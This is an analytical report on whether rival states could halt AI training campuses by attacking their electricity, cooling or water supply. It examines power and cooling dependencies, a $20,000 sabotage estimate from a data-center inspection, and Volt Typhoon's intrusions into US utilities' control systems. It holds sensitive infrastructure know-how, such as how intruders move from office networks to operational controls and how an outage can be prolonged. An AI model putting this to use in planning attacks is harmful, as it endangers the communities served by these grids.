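# Attacks on the electricity and cooling of AI data centers

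## What an AI campus needs from outside

An AI campus is a site with one or more data center buildings where a company or a state trains or runs AI models. The site's chips are linked into a cluster that works as one computer. The cluster constantly needs two things from outside: electricity, and a way to get rid of the heat that nearly all of that electricity turns into. Some forecasts of human-level AI in the late 2020s treat this dependence as a weakness. On that view, a rival state could leave the chips intact but idle by disrupting the electricity, fuel, cooling or water that serves the cluster (the supply route), without having to break in through its networks, software, hardware or staff (the inside route).

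How well that would work depends on the equipment between the grid and the chips, and on how much of it keeps running when grid power fails.

### From the transmission grid to the chips

A campus takes its power from the transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity over long distances. The power arrives through a substation, where transformers and switches change its voltage and direct it. The biggest machines there are large power transformers, which are built to order and can take years to replace. Cables and smaller transformers then spread the power among the buildings.

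Backup power comes from batteries and generators. The batteries, which are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), provide power for seconds or minutes until generators on the site take over and run for as long as they have fuel. Together they provide most of a campus's ride-through, the ability to keep running through a short loss or disturbance of power or cooling. Grid faults in Northern Virginia have tested this ability at full scale. Power goes from the UPS to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert it, and regulators next to each chip reduce the voltage to less than one volt.

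Some of the electricity turns to heat at every step. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the loss at 2 to 3 percent in the campus's own distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack supplies and 8 to 12 percent in the regulators. Operators sum up the overhead outside the computing equipment, cooling included, in a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

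PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy delivered to the computing equipment

The overhead is then 1 − 1/PUE of the electricity the campus draws. Mughees and colleagues assume a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, which puts the overhead at 9.1 to 16.7 percent.

At those ratios, a campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), delivers about 830 to 910 MW to its racks. One current Nvidia rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 AI chips and uses 190 to 230 kilowatts. A campus with only these racks could power some 3,600 to 4,800 of them, or very roughly 300,000 chips. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) gives under 100 MW as the usual size of a data center before AI, and 300 MW to 10 GW for AI training campuses, though the top of that range is a projection. The largest operating sites it describes are 2 GW campuses that are only partly running, so 1 GW is a fair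 figure for a big campus today.

Connecting a load of that size to the grid takes years. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Grid to Chip* that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the work on the grid side takes 5 to 10 years. They cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. These figures are for new equipment and new connections. After an outage, a utility may restore power far sooner if it has a spare or can feed the campus over another line. The long waits explain the turn to on-site generation, which means power plants at or beside a campus that mainly serve it. In Ireland, the grid operator EirGrid began in December 2025 to require data centers above a fairly low size to provide generation on or near the site, Song and colleagues report. A campus that runs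 with no connection to the public grid is called islanded.

### From the chips to the outside air

A gigawatt campus has to shed close to a gigawatt of heat around the clock. *Data Centers*, a University of Georgia primer (Livio, Gattie and colleagues, 2025), lists the usual equipment: chillers (large refrigeration machines); cooling towers, which release heat to the outside air, largely by evaporating water; units that blow cooled air through the halls; and sometimes tanks of stored water. At around 200 kilowatts a rack, air cooling alone is not enough. Coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up their heat, and passes it through a heat exchanger to a second loop of water. Pumps send that water to the chillers, the towers or banks of outdoor fans, where the heat leaves the site.

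At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and all other overhead together take less than 17 percent of a data center's electricity. Livio and colleagues repeat an older, common estimate that cooling alone takes 30 to 40 percent, which is too high for data centers in this PUE range.

Cooling uses a smaller share of the electricity than the chips do, but the campus cannot run without it. Pumps, fans and chillers all run on electricity, so an outage that backup power does not cover stops both the cooling and the chips. If the generators powered the chips but not the pumps, the campus would still have to shut down. Cooling can also fail while the power stays on. The computers that control pumps and chillers, like those that control breakers in a substation, are operational technology (OT), and a fault or an intruder there can stop the flow of coolant without affecting the grid. How long the chips can then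 keep running depends on how densely they are packed and how much cold water the site has stored, and real failures are a better guide to that time than design figures.

A site that cools by evaporation also depends on an outside water supply, which can be interrupted without an attack. Among the obstacles to new projects, Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that in 2026 suspended the water supply to one data center for 12 months.

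### What a stop costs a training run

A conventional data center serves many unrelated users. A training campus, as Bashir and colleagues describe it, runs one enormous computation on tens of thousands of chips that must wait for one another at fixed points. According to Mughees and colleagues, the power a facility draws from the grid can fall within seconds from nearly full to a floor of 20 to 25 percent while the chips exchange results or save their work, and then jump back up. Because the chips depend on one another, an attacker might not need to cut power to the whole site. If one hall drops out, the rest of the run may have to wait until engineers take the missing machines out of the job.

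A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state at one point in a training run. After a stop, engineers reload the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since it was saved.

A training run of this kind lasts from several days to several months. If there is a recent checkpoint, a one-hour outage delays the run by that hour plus the time needed to restart the machines and repeat the work done since the checkpoint. Campuses that run finished models for users have no long computation to resume, but users lose the service until the power returns.

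### The argument under test

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that rival states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a trade-press summary by Maginative, describes an escalation ladder that places overt cyberattacks on power grids or cooling systems above covert tampering with training runs and below the physical destruction of data centers. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, describes a longer ladder, with covert damage to grid connections near the bottom and missile strikes on data centers and grid infrastructure further up.

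Written out, the case for the supply route needs four premises.

1. The supply is easier to reach than the cluster.
2. Losing the supply stops the computing.
3. The stop lasts long enough to matter.
4. The attacker can bear the consequences.

All three have to hold, and they depend on different kinds of facts. The first is about security and the second about engineering. The third depends on repairs and on how much disruption is enough. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months, which requires far more than stopping a cluster for a weekend. He writes that computing power is at present very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, but he gives this only one sentence in a list of counterpoints and does not distinguish the chips from the electricity and cooling they need.

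He is more doubtful about the fourth premise. China may reasonably fear fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil, and because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power, the other side may see an attack as a greater escalation than the attacker intended. For those who want sabotage to remain a usable threat, he suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This suggestion assumes that an attacker can hit a campus without hitting its neighbors.

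### How *AI 2027* treats power

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most concrete scenario of an attack on a cluster's supply. It is a month-by-month story of the near future in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, towards superintelligence.

In AI 2027, power first matters in deciding where to build. In mid-2026 China sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which AI 2027 calls the largest in the world, and directs more than 80 percent of its new AI chips there. The zone draws 2 GW and holds 40 percent of the country's AI computing by February 2027, rising to 4 GW and 60 percent by August. OpenBrain also has 2 GW when the story starts in late 2025, but spreads it across several U.S. campuses linked by fibre-optic cable. This makes OpenBrain much less exposed, since the loss of one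 campus would remove only part of its computing, while DeepCent would lose most of its own if the zone were lost.

After Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model in February 2027, the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the first attacks on the zone. By then the Chinese have air-gapped the zone (closed its external connections) and sealed off its parts from one another, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan for kinetic (physical) attacks on Chinese data centers. That passage does not mention the data centers' electricity.

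The story then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain slows down for the sake of safety, DeepCent works entirely from the zone by December 2027. According to a note, this centralization has improved security but also brought risks from a single point of failure. According to another note, for February 2028, the most promising attacks on such a secure zone are external: the supply chain of incoming chips, the few humans involved, and "disrupting power or other resource provisions". At that point the United States is slowing China's progress by 40 percent, up from about 25 percent two months earlier. The 40 percent covers all attacks and includes the time China loses to its own precautions.

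That is a narrower claim than the four premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues support the first by elimination, since the zone's networks are closed and an attacker has to look elsewhere. For the second and third, the note gives no mechanism or length of outage. It attributes an unstated part of a slowdown to the attack and describes no complete shutdown of the cluster. If anything, their choice of site makes the fourth premise harder to accept. The site is next to a nuclear power plant, so an attacker would have little transmission line to disrupt and would otherwise have to attack the plant itself.

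### Four questions for every case

Forecasts cannot settle the premises, but real intrusions, outages and strikes can test them. For that purpose each premise becomes a question.

*Access* is how hard the supply was to reach. An attacker who gets into a utility's email is still far from reaching the operational technology (OT) that opens its breakers, and a missile needs no network access, so an assessment of access has to specify what the attacker actually reached.

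*Effect* means whether the computing stopped. Many reports on attacks and grid faults record how much electricity failed to arrive, which is a different measurement because batteries and generators can keep the computers running.

*Duration* is the time from when the chips stop doing useful work until they resume it, which may be well after power returns. It includes restarting the cooling, checking for damage, and redoing the work lost since the last checkpoint.

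*Consequences* covers whether the attacker was exposed or faced retaliation, and how the attack affected the homes, hospitals and businesses that shared the supply.

Almost no single event can be used to answer all four questions. An accidental cooling failure can show how fast a hall overheats, but it can't show how an attacker operates. An intrusion that never led to an outage provides evidence only about access.

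### A region in the dark and a campus in the dark

Most known attacks on electricity supplies were aimed at populated areas, but the argument examined here is about a single customer, the AI campus. In a regional blackout, the grid fails over a wide area and everyone on it loses power, including the campus. A campus can also lose its supply while the grid around it is still working.

Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW campus would equal 6.2 percent of peak demand in PJM, the grid region that contains Northern Virginia, and 38.6 percent in New England. For a 1 GW campus, the shares are about 0.6 and 3.9 percent. An attacker who blacked out all of PJM at its peak to stop one 1 GW campus would also cut off roughly 160 times as much demand that had nothing to do with AI. That bears heavily on the fourth premise. It does not strengthen the second, because a large campus is one of the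 few customers in the region with its own batteries and generators.

Recovery also depends on whether the wider grid or only the campus's own connection has failed. After a blackout in which nothing broke, grid operators restart power plants and bring lines back in stages, and the campus regains power along with everyone else, or sooner if they give it priority. If the campus has lost only its own connection, its neighbors still have power, and it has to wait for that fault to be fixed. If someone opened a switch, it can be closed again within minutes. If a large power transformer is damaged and there is no spare, the wait could be very long.

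A "load loss" in a grid report is not, by itself, evidence that any chips went idle. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center demand to disappear from the grid within seconds. Bashir and colleagues write that this load tripped offline, while Mughees and colleagues write that the facilities transferred their demand to backup systems behind the meter. Both descriptions mean a sudden drop in demand for a grid operator, but the first suggests that the clusters stopped and the second that they kept running.

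## What inspectors found at a US AI data center

In November 2024, a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals walked through an American data center that housed AI clusters for a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud computing services. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, went with them. Their firm advises the US government on AI and national security. The visit was part of a year-long study of how a government-backed superintelligence project might work and how a rival might wreck it.

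*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on the visit and on interviews with over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, data center builders, former government hackers and export-control experts. Its central claim about sabotage is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for more than six months. If they are right, sabotage would be cheap and the shutdown long, which is most of what would make it worthwhile to an attacker.

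The authors agreed to withhold the components and methods from the public version, so readers cannot tell whether the strike would hit the power, the cooling or the computing equipment, and therefore whether it belongs to the supply route at all. The claim is much stronger evidence about how well guards and walls protect a site than about how exposed the site's electricity is.

### Where the figures come from

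The claim combines estimates from two people. An operator with front-line experience of such operations estimated that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000, provided the attacker had the necessary parts. Harris and Harris then asked the site's security lead how long he would need to get the facility running again. "A year? Six months at least," he answered. The $30,000 figure is Harris and Harris's upper limit for the cost of another attack that an operator outlined. By these estimates, each dollar the attacker spends idles roughly $67,000 to $100,000 of property.

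Nobody carried out the attack, and the $20,000 price is one man's estimate. He knows such operations from the inside, which gives the estimate considerable weight, but he had permission to be on the site. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast interview, Edouard Harris describes the operators walking through the site and asking what would happen if someone did this or that to a piece of equipment. An attacker would have to find out some other way. The published text doesn't break down the $20,000, so it is unclear whether the sum covers scouting the site, paying people and getting them away, or only the strike.

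The repair time has even less evidence behind it, only a single spoken estimate from the security lead. He presumably knows his own site and suppliers, and Harris and Harris support his estimate by reporting that many critical components are on back-order for years. But they concede that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably, and a government that thought the site vital would surely use them. They also expect China, which makes many of the parts, to let deliveries slow in a race, which would lengthen the wait. Six months is at least realistic, since repairs at Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, which drones hit in March 2026, have taken longer than that.

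The figures also change in the podcast retelling, where the site is worth $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the outage lasts about a year, and the attack costs "$30", presumably a transcription error for $30,000. The fivefold difference in the site's value doesn't change the argument much, but it suggests that all three figures are rough. Edouard Harris also calls the weaknesses basically universal across data centers, although the report describes only one inspection.

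The one account of a real attempt is in Perrigo's April 2025 TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. It says the report's authors had heard of an attack on a specific component at a similar data center. The attack failed, but it would have taken the whole facility offline for months if it had worked. TIME got the story secondhand, with no date, place or attacker, so it shows at most that someone else has thought of such an attack.

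### A cheap fix

According to one of the operators, simple and inexpensive additions to the site would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris put the price at a few hundred thousand dollars, which is at least ten times the cost of the attack but well under 0.05% of the cost of a $2 billion site. They describe the site as it was in late 2024, and the owner could remove much of the vulnerability by paying for these additions. They do not report how many owners have done so.

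The fix would also change who can attack. As things stood, Edouard Harris says in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a smart person with some time and money could carry out the strike, so a state could hire someone to do it and deny involvement. He grants that nothing at the site would stop a cruise missile. The authors want protection good enough that an attacker needs a large, visible operation, because the victim can trace that and retaliate. By their account, the fix, a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of hardware, therefore matters as much to the fourth premise, whether the attacker can bear the consequences, as to the first.

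Losing one site for six months would still fall short of Delaney's six-month threshold, which applies to American AI development as a whole, because the company may have other sites.

### The way in through networks and staff

Harris and Harris give far more of their report to the inside route, and they do not find it much harder.

A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who has them run it. The other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that security staff and managers knew about both flaws and did not fix them for months. Other interviewees said that outsiders had in the past compromised software libraries that leading labs use. Former intelligence officers described how the Chinese state puts pressure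 on researchers through their relatives and property in China. A single Taiwanese firm makes 70 percent of one kind of auxiliary chip that AI servers rely on, and the authors assume that Chinese intelligence is already targeting that firm. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence said that every leading American lab was almost certainly badly penetrated by China.

Almost all of this, like the claim about the $20,000 strike, comes from anonymous sources, several of whom had left the companies they criticized. OpenAI told TIME that the claims "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current practice. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with the authors when Perrigo asked him. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked into the chip designer Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and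 that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

Besides the failed attack on a component, the authors told TIME about a second incident, in which an attacker stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center. Two anecdotes are only weak evidence that theft is more likely to succeed than sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

People in the field rate a data center's internal security on a scale that RAND, an American research organization, published in May 2024. It runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), and each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Lee (2025) writes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the think tank New America, that an SL1 system can hold off amateurs. An SL3 system should hold off criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations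 and insiders, and SL2 falls between the two. An SL4 system should defeat most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, and an SL5 system should defeat the top-priority operations of the best of those services.

At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, the hardware disables most communication, and staff rigorously and routinely inspect devices. A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that even people who know the RAND study and understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard this would be to achieve. Another cyber operative said that current clusters were "not even close to being close."

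An AI security expert who works with the labs estimated that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a lab that started when the report came out in April 2025 would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027. SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. In its reply to TIME that month, OpenAI claimed "a rigorous security program" but did not name a level. The labs have had a year and a half since then to improve.

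RAND's scale measures protection against the theft of weights. Harris and Harris point out that it does not cover attacks meant to disable or destroy the computers. A company could therefore meet SL5 in a building that a cheap strike would close, or fail SL3 even though its machines stood behind excellent walls. A low level also doesn't show that an intruder could stop a training run, although sabotage is easier than theft in one respect, because the intruder doesn't need to get an enormous file out of the building unnoticed.

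### Why a soft inside matters for the supply route

The first premise is that the supply is easier to reach than the cluster. Evidence that a data center is easy to damage supports only part of this, because the premise also requires the cluster's own networks and staff to be harder to reach. The same report that made the $20,000 strike famous argues at length that they are not.

An attacker who can get inside also has reasons to prefer that to cutting the power. He can steal the model as well as interfere with it, he can stay for months, and the victim may never be sure that anyone was there. Some of the security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, think that on the current course a rival will most likely steal the weights when an American lab gets close to superintelligence and then sabotage the training, possibly without the lab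 knowing. In the podcast, Jeremie Harris says the engineers would see a buggy training run that nobody could explain. Such an attacker wants the cluster to keep running until the theft is complete, because cutting its power would interrupt his own work.

In *AI 2027*, attackers turn to the power supply only after the Chinese zone has closed its networks. If Harris and Harris are even roughly right, American clusters in 2025 were nowhere near that point. Attacking the power supply becomes the easier option only after the defender has done hard and expensive work on internal security, which is the kind of work labs are doing to try to climb RAND's scale. A lab that reaches SL4 or SL5 against theft but spends nothing on protection against damage would push attackers towards targets outside the building, such as the power supply.

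Physical damage may stop work for longer than a software intrusion. Once engineers find an intrusion, they can clean the machines and reload a checkpoint, though finding it could take a long time. If an essential part is broken and the supplier has none, they have to wait. So the Gladstone figures, if they hold up, support the third premise, about duration, more than the first.

Destroying a data center only delays a developer that has a copy of the model's weights elsewhere, and Harris and Harris note that a developer can keep one fairly easily. An attack can also make the weights easier to steal, because a lab that loses its most secure data center must either stop or move the work to a less secure one. Harris and Harris therefore conclude that a lab in a race cannot protect its weights without also protecting its buildings, which makes RAND's separation of theft from sabotage look rather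 artificial. They allow an exception for rivals who only want to stop each other and don't want to build superintelligence themselves, which are the rivals MAIM describes.

### Physical protection since the inspection

Two later assessments cover the protection of data centers. Neither describes an inspection of its own, and both deal with rules better than with physical barriers.

Lee's paper, published in September 2025, draws on more than 100 sources and five expert interviews. It is mostly about cyberattacks, but its framework includes physical access as one of six layers of security. Lee agrees that commercial operators are typically not equipped to defend against state operations. Her passage on sabotage through Chinese-made parts, which also threatens the electricity grid, follows Harris and Harris so closely that it should not count as independent evidence.

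Lee disagrees with Harris and Harris about the remedy. She holds that the technical measures an AI data center needs are generally well known, thanks to RAND and to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that worked out what SL4 would require in hardware, networks, supply chains and physical access. She thinks companies lack a reason to adopt them. Harris and Harris think that industry does not know what threats it faces, because the relevant methods of attack are secret, and that only intelligence agencies and former operators can say what a secure site looks like. Lee has a fair case on theft, but the inspection supports the Harrises on sabotage, since the site's own operators had apparently not seen a weakness that a visitor spotted on a walk.

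The federal government has not supplied the missing reason. Lee writes that an executive order of January 2025 required companies that wanted to build AI data centers on federal land to submit security proposals, but President Trump revoked it that July. Trump's AI Action Plan, released the same month, opened federal land without such a condition and called for high-security standards only for data centers that the military and intelligence agencies use. Those standards still did not exist in June 2026, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank.

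That report finds no general federal minimum for the physical security of AI data centers and no federal rule requiring their staff to pass a background check. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet physical security requirements, but most private operators do not have to. Lee had written that a 2024 presidential memorandum designated data centers as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project reads the memorandum differently, because AI data centers are not among the 16 sectors it lists and so fall under several sectors and agencies at once. No single agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on an AI data center.

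Operators seem more worried about physical security than they were. In a 2026 industry survey cited by the American Security Project, 61 percent of respondents named it as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey measures concern, which can rise even while protection improves. A count of actual intrusions would be better evidence, but companies do not have to report them and rarely do, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that sites are safe.

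The think tank considers Americans more likely than foreign states to physically attack a data center on US soil, and it mentions homemade explosives that protesters and anti-AI groups have used against data center equipment. It also says insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches from outside, but its source is a report on data breaches, which covers theft more than damage. If a strike costs $20,000, as Gladstone claims, a small group with a grievance could afford one, and such a group has no stake in whether the United States or China is ahead.

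The American Security Project asks for $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing. That would be $4 spent on defenses for every $1,000 spent on computing.

The electricity supply may be better protected than the AI data centers that use it. The US high-voltage system works under federal security standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which ranks insiders as the top threat to the system. AI data centers in the same regions have no equivalent standards or threat ranking. Most of the water systems that serve large groups of data centers, however, belong to towns or rural cooperatives with minimal IT staff and outdated control systems, and the American Security Project found little research on how secure they are.

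## Chinese access to US electric utilities

Federal security standards for the grid have not kept Chinese state hackers out of American electric utilities. The best-documented intruder is a group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, and US officials say it has spent years inside power, water, transport and communications companies. The officials describe pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime to disrupt it later. As of December 2025, nobody had confirmed that such an intrusion caused a blackout, according to Today's General Counsel's *US Energy Vulnerabilities and China Threat Discussed at House Hearing* (2025).

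The case is therefore relevant mainly to the first premise, about access. It also gives some idea of why China wants that access, which helps in judging whether China would ever use it up by attacking an AI campus.

### Why US agencies suspect planned sabotage

The main public document is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory of February 2024 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI. The three agencies had responded to intrusions at victims' sites. They confirmed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had entered the office networks of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were on the US mainland and in outlying territories, including Guam, a Pacific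 island with large US military bases.

The agencies saw signs that the intruders had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. That would put the earliest break-ins in early 2019 or before, but *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021.

The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group wanted to be able to move from office networks to OT and disrupt whatever the OT controls. They inferred this from how the intruders behaved. Once Volt Typhoon had working accounts, it did very little except look around and renew its stolen passwords, whereas an ordinary spy would keep copying documents. At one victim it probably took password data from three servers over four years. In one case where it did collect files, CISA and its partners found diagrams and documents about control systems, switchgear and relays, the devices that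 detect faults and trip breakers. Someone who wants to operate or break the equipment needs these documents, but most other spies have little use for them. The choice of victims also looked odd for espionage, since some were small organizations with weak security that mattered mainly because they served a larger organization or an important place.

This is a reasonable inference, but the agencies published no Chinese order or plan to support it, and an army might collect the same diagrams for a contingency that never comes. Bamber and Shelley report that in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence in a narrower conclusion, that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. The agencies presumably became more confident because of what they saw inside the victims' networks.

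### What happened at Littleton

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments are a small public utility serving the towns of Littleton and Boxborough, Massachusetts. WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, reports in its notice *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) that Volt Typhoon had been in the utility's systems since February 2023 and that the utility noticed the breach shortly before Thanksgiving that year. Miller (2025) testified to a congressional commission that the intruders remained undetected for over 300 days. WaterISAC's dates allow at most 294 days, so Miller's figure may include some time after the discovery.

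Miller also says that the utility discovered the breach only after the FBI alerted it. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the utility was already installing monitoring tools from Dragos, an OT security company, and sped up the work after the discovery.

The intruders took data about the utility's OT, but it is less clear how close they came to controlling it. Miller says they infiltrated the OT systems themselves. Dragos (2025), which helped the utility respond, writes in a case study that they compromised the network "to collect data on OT systems", and elsewhere refers to a breach within the utility's critical systems. It is unclear from either description whether they had a working connection to the controls or had only copied documents about them. According to Miller, they did not disrupt operations.

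Littleton's utility serves only two towns, and an intruder with full control of its equipment could have blacked out both. SecurityWeek's headline puts the hackers inside the US electric grid, which is true only in the sense that this small utility is part of the grid. A utility of this size would not run the substation that feeds a gigawatt campus. The intrusion is better evidence of how widely the group searches, and of how long a small utility can fail to notice an intruder, than of any ability to turn off a cluster.

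### From the office network to a lasting outage

A utility's office network carries email, billing and staff accounts. A separate operational technology (OT) network connects the control room to breakers, relays and measuring devices. Staff need to reach the OT network from the office network, for example to work on a substation from a desk. An intruder looks for the computers they use to make that connection.

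According to CISA, Volt Typhoon usually enters through an internet-facing device. It steals an administrator's password and from then on looks much like an employee. It relies on tools already on the victim's machines, so security programs have little new software to detect. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving from server to server until they reached one next to the operational technology (OT). That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, and the agencies concluded that the intruders potentially had access to all of them. At another victim, the intruders got into one control system and could have entered a second.

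The agencies say such access could also be used to interfere with the cooling of server rooms. They were writing about the organizations Volt Typhoon had entered, not AI campuses, but cooling at an AI campus also depends on operational technology (OT).

To cause an outage, an intruder who has gotten into a utility's OT still has to learn which commands do what at that site, because utilities use different equipment and set it up differently. He then has to send the commands at the right moment without the operators stopping him. If a large campus has more than one transformer or line, he has to disconnect all of them together. Even then, the campus loses power only if its batteries and generators fail or run out.

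Making the outage last is even harder. Operators can close an opened breaker, by hand if necessary, which has limited attackers who cut power in other countries. To prolong the outage, the intruder must keep operators from seeing or controlling their equipment, or damage something that is slow to replace. Grid equipment has protective devices that disconnect it when a current or voltage goes out of range, which also cuts the power but protects the equipment from damage.

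*Power Surge* (2025), a chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), to which Miller testified, states that Volt Typhoon used its access to identify points with outsized control over the grid. It argues that disrupting a key power station or substation could have caused a crisis on the scale of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was not an attack. That blackout stopped transport, communications, water and other services for 18 hours. Such an outage is an emergency for a country, but a training run with a recent checkpoint would lose little more than those 18 hours, even if none of the campus's generators worked.

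Utilities may also be better at recovering from an attack than at noticing one. *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities* (Tonkin, 2026), a slide presentation for Dragos, reports that electric utilities that rehearsed attacks in 2025 had major difficulty with detection and none with recovery. These were tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident without touching equipment, so they may understate how hard recovery is. Tonkin elsewhere gives recovery times of one to three weeks, based on tests, exercises and real incidents across industries. Three weeks would hurt a developer in a close race, but it is a small part of the six months that Delaney requires, and a utility can restore power before it finishes cleaning its computers.

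### What Dragos reported in 2026

Dragos tracks a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps technically with Volt Typhoon. Around the time of the joint advisory, Dragos said Voltzite had reached only the office networks of electric companies and was "knocking on the door" of their control systems, according to Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*.

By February 2026, Dragos had raised its assessment of Voltzite to Stage 2 of a standard model of industrial attacks, according to a press release for its annual report (Dragos, 2026). In Stage 1, attackers get in, and in Stage 2, they develop and use the ability to affect the physical process. Voltzite had reached engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to set up industrial controllers. There it copied configuration files and alarm data, and looked for conditions that would make the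 process shut down.

Dragos's documents differ on where this happened. The press release places it at US midstream pipeline operations, which carry oil or gas between the wells and the distributors. Tonkin, whose slides are for electric companies, places what appears to be the same activity "at electric organizations". CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) has "energy and midstream pipeline operations", which could cover both. Only activity at electric organizations would be direct evidence about the supply route, although a gas pipeline can affect a campus indirectly, through the power plants that burn the gas. Until Dragos reconciles the accounts, the activity at pipelines is best treated as established and the activity at electric utilities as probable.

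Tonkin counts Voltzite's work as mapping control loops. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, and a device such as a valve or breaker makes the correction. An intruder who has the alarm settings knows how far to push the process to make it stop, which is much more useful to a saboteur than a stolen manual. Even if this work put Voltzite inside the control loop, the group was there to collect information, and Dragos describes no command that stopped a process or cut a supply. But an engineering workstation can also change a controller's settings, so the group may have needed little more access to do harm.

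Dragos also reports that a group it calls Sylvanite breaks into organizations and passes the access to Voltzite. Dragos staff found Sylvanite inside US electric and water utilities while responding to incidents there. Tonkin says that in one electric utility, Sylvanite handed its access to Voltzite within days, where the same progress used to take weeks. This is a firmer claim about electric utilities than the one about engineering workstations, but it covers only initial access, and the slides do not describe how far Voltzite got with it.

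The company sells defenses that utilities are more likely to want after findings like these. It has also had access to the victims' networks, which few outsiders get, and it said earlier that the intruders had not yet reached OT, which suggests that it doesn't always choose the most alarming interpretation. But others can't check its work, because the raw evidence belongs to customers who have reasons to stay anonymous.

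In *The Record's Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, says there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He adds that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities will never be able to. An AI campus that needs a gigawatt is more likely to deal with a large power company than with a small utility like Littleton's, so the average American utility is probably easier to enter than the ones a big cluster depends on. A campus that relies on a small town's water system has less reason to expect that its supplier can find and remove the group.

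### A new network in October 2026

American authorities have tried to take away the hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon hides behind. The group routes its traffic through these devices, which include home and small-office routers, so that an intrusion seems to come from an ordinary address. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that in April 2026, CISA and partners in several countries described such networks as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect across the internet. Low risk and deniability let the group hold its access with little fear of consequences, but they would protect it less after an outage, when the victim's government would have a strong reason to find out who was responsible.

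*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defense and critical infrastructure networks. Unnamed sources cited in the article say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

Researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company that carries a lot of internet traffic, published findings on the group the same month. They call its new way of reaching targets Silent Train. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the hackers build a path through up to six virtual networks and hijacked devices for each target and never reuse it. Michael Horka, the Lumen analyst McLaughlin interviewed, lists government, defense, communications, water, rail and aviation as targets. He doesn't mention electricity, so the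 case that the new operation reached electric utilities rests on DiMolfetta's anonymous sources, and "utilities" could also mean water or gas.

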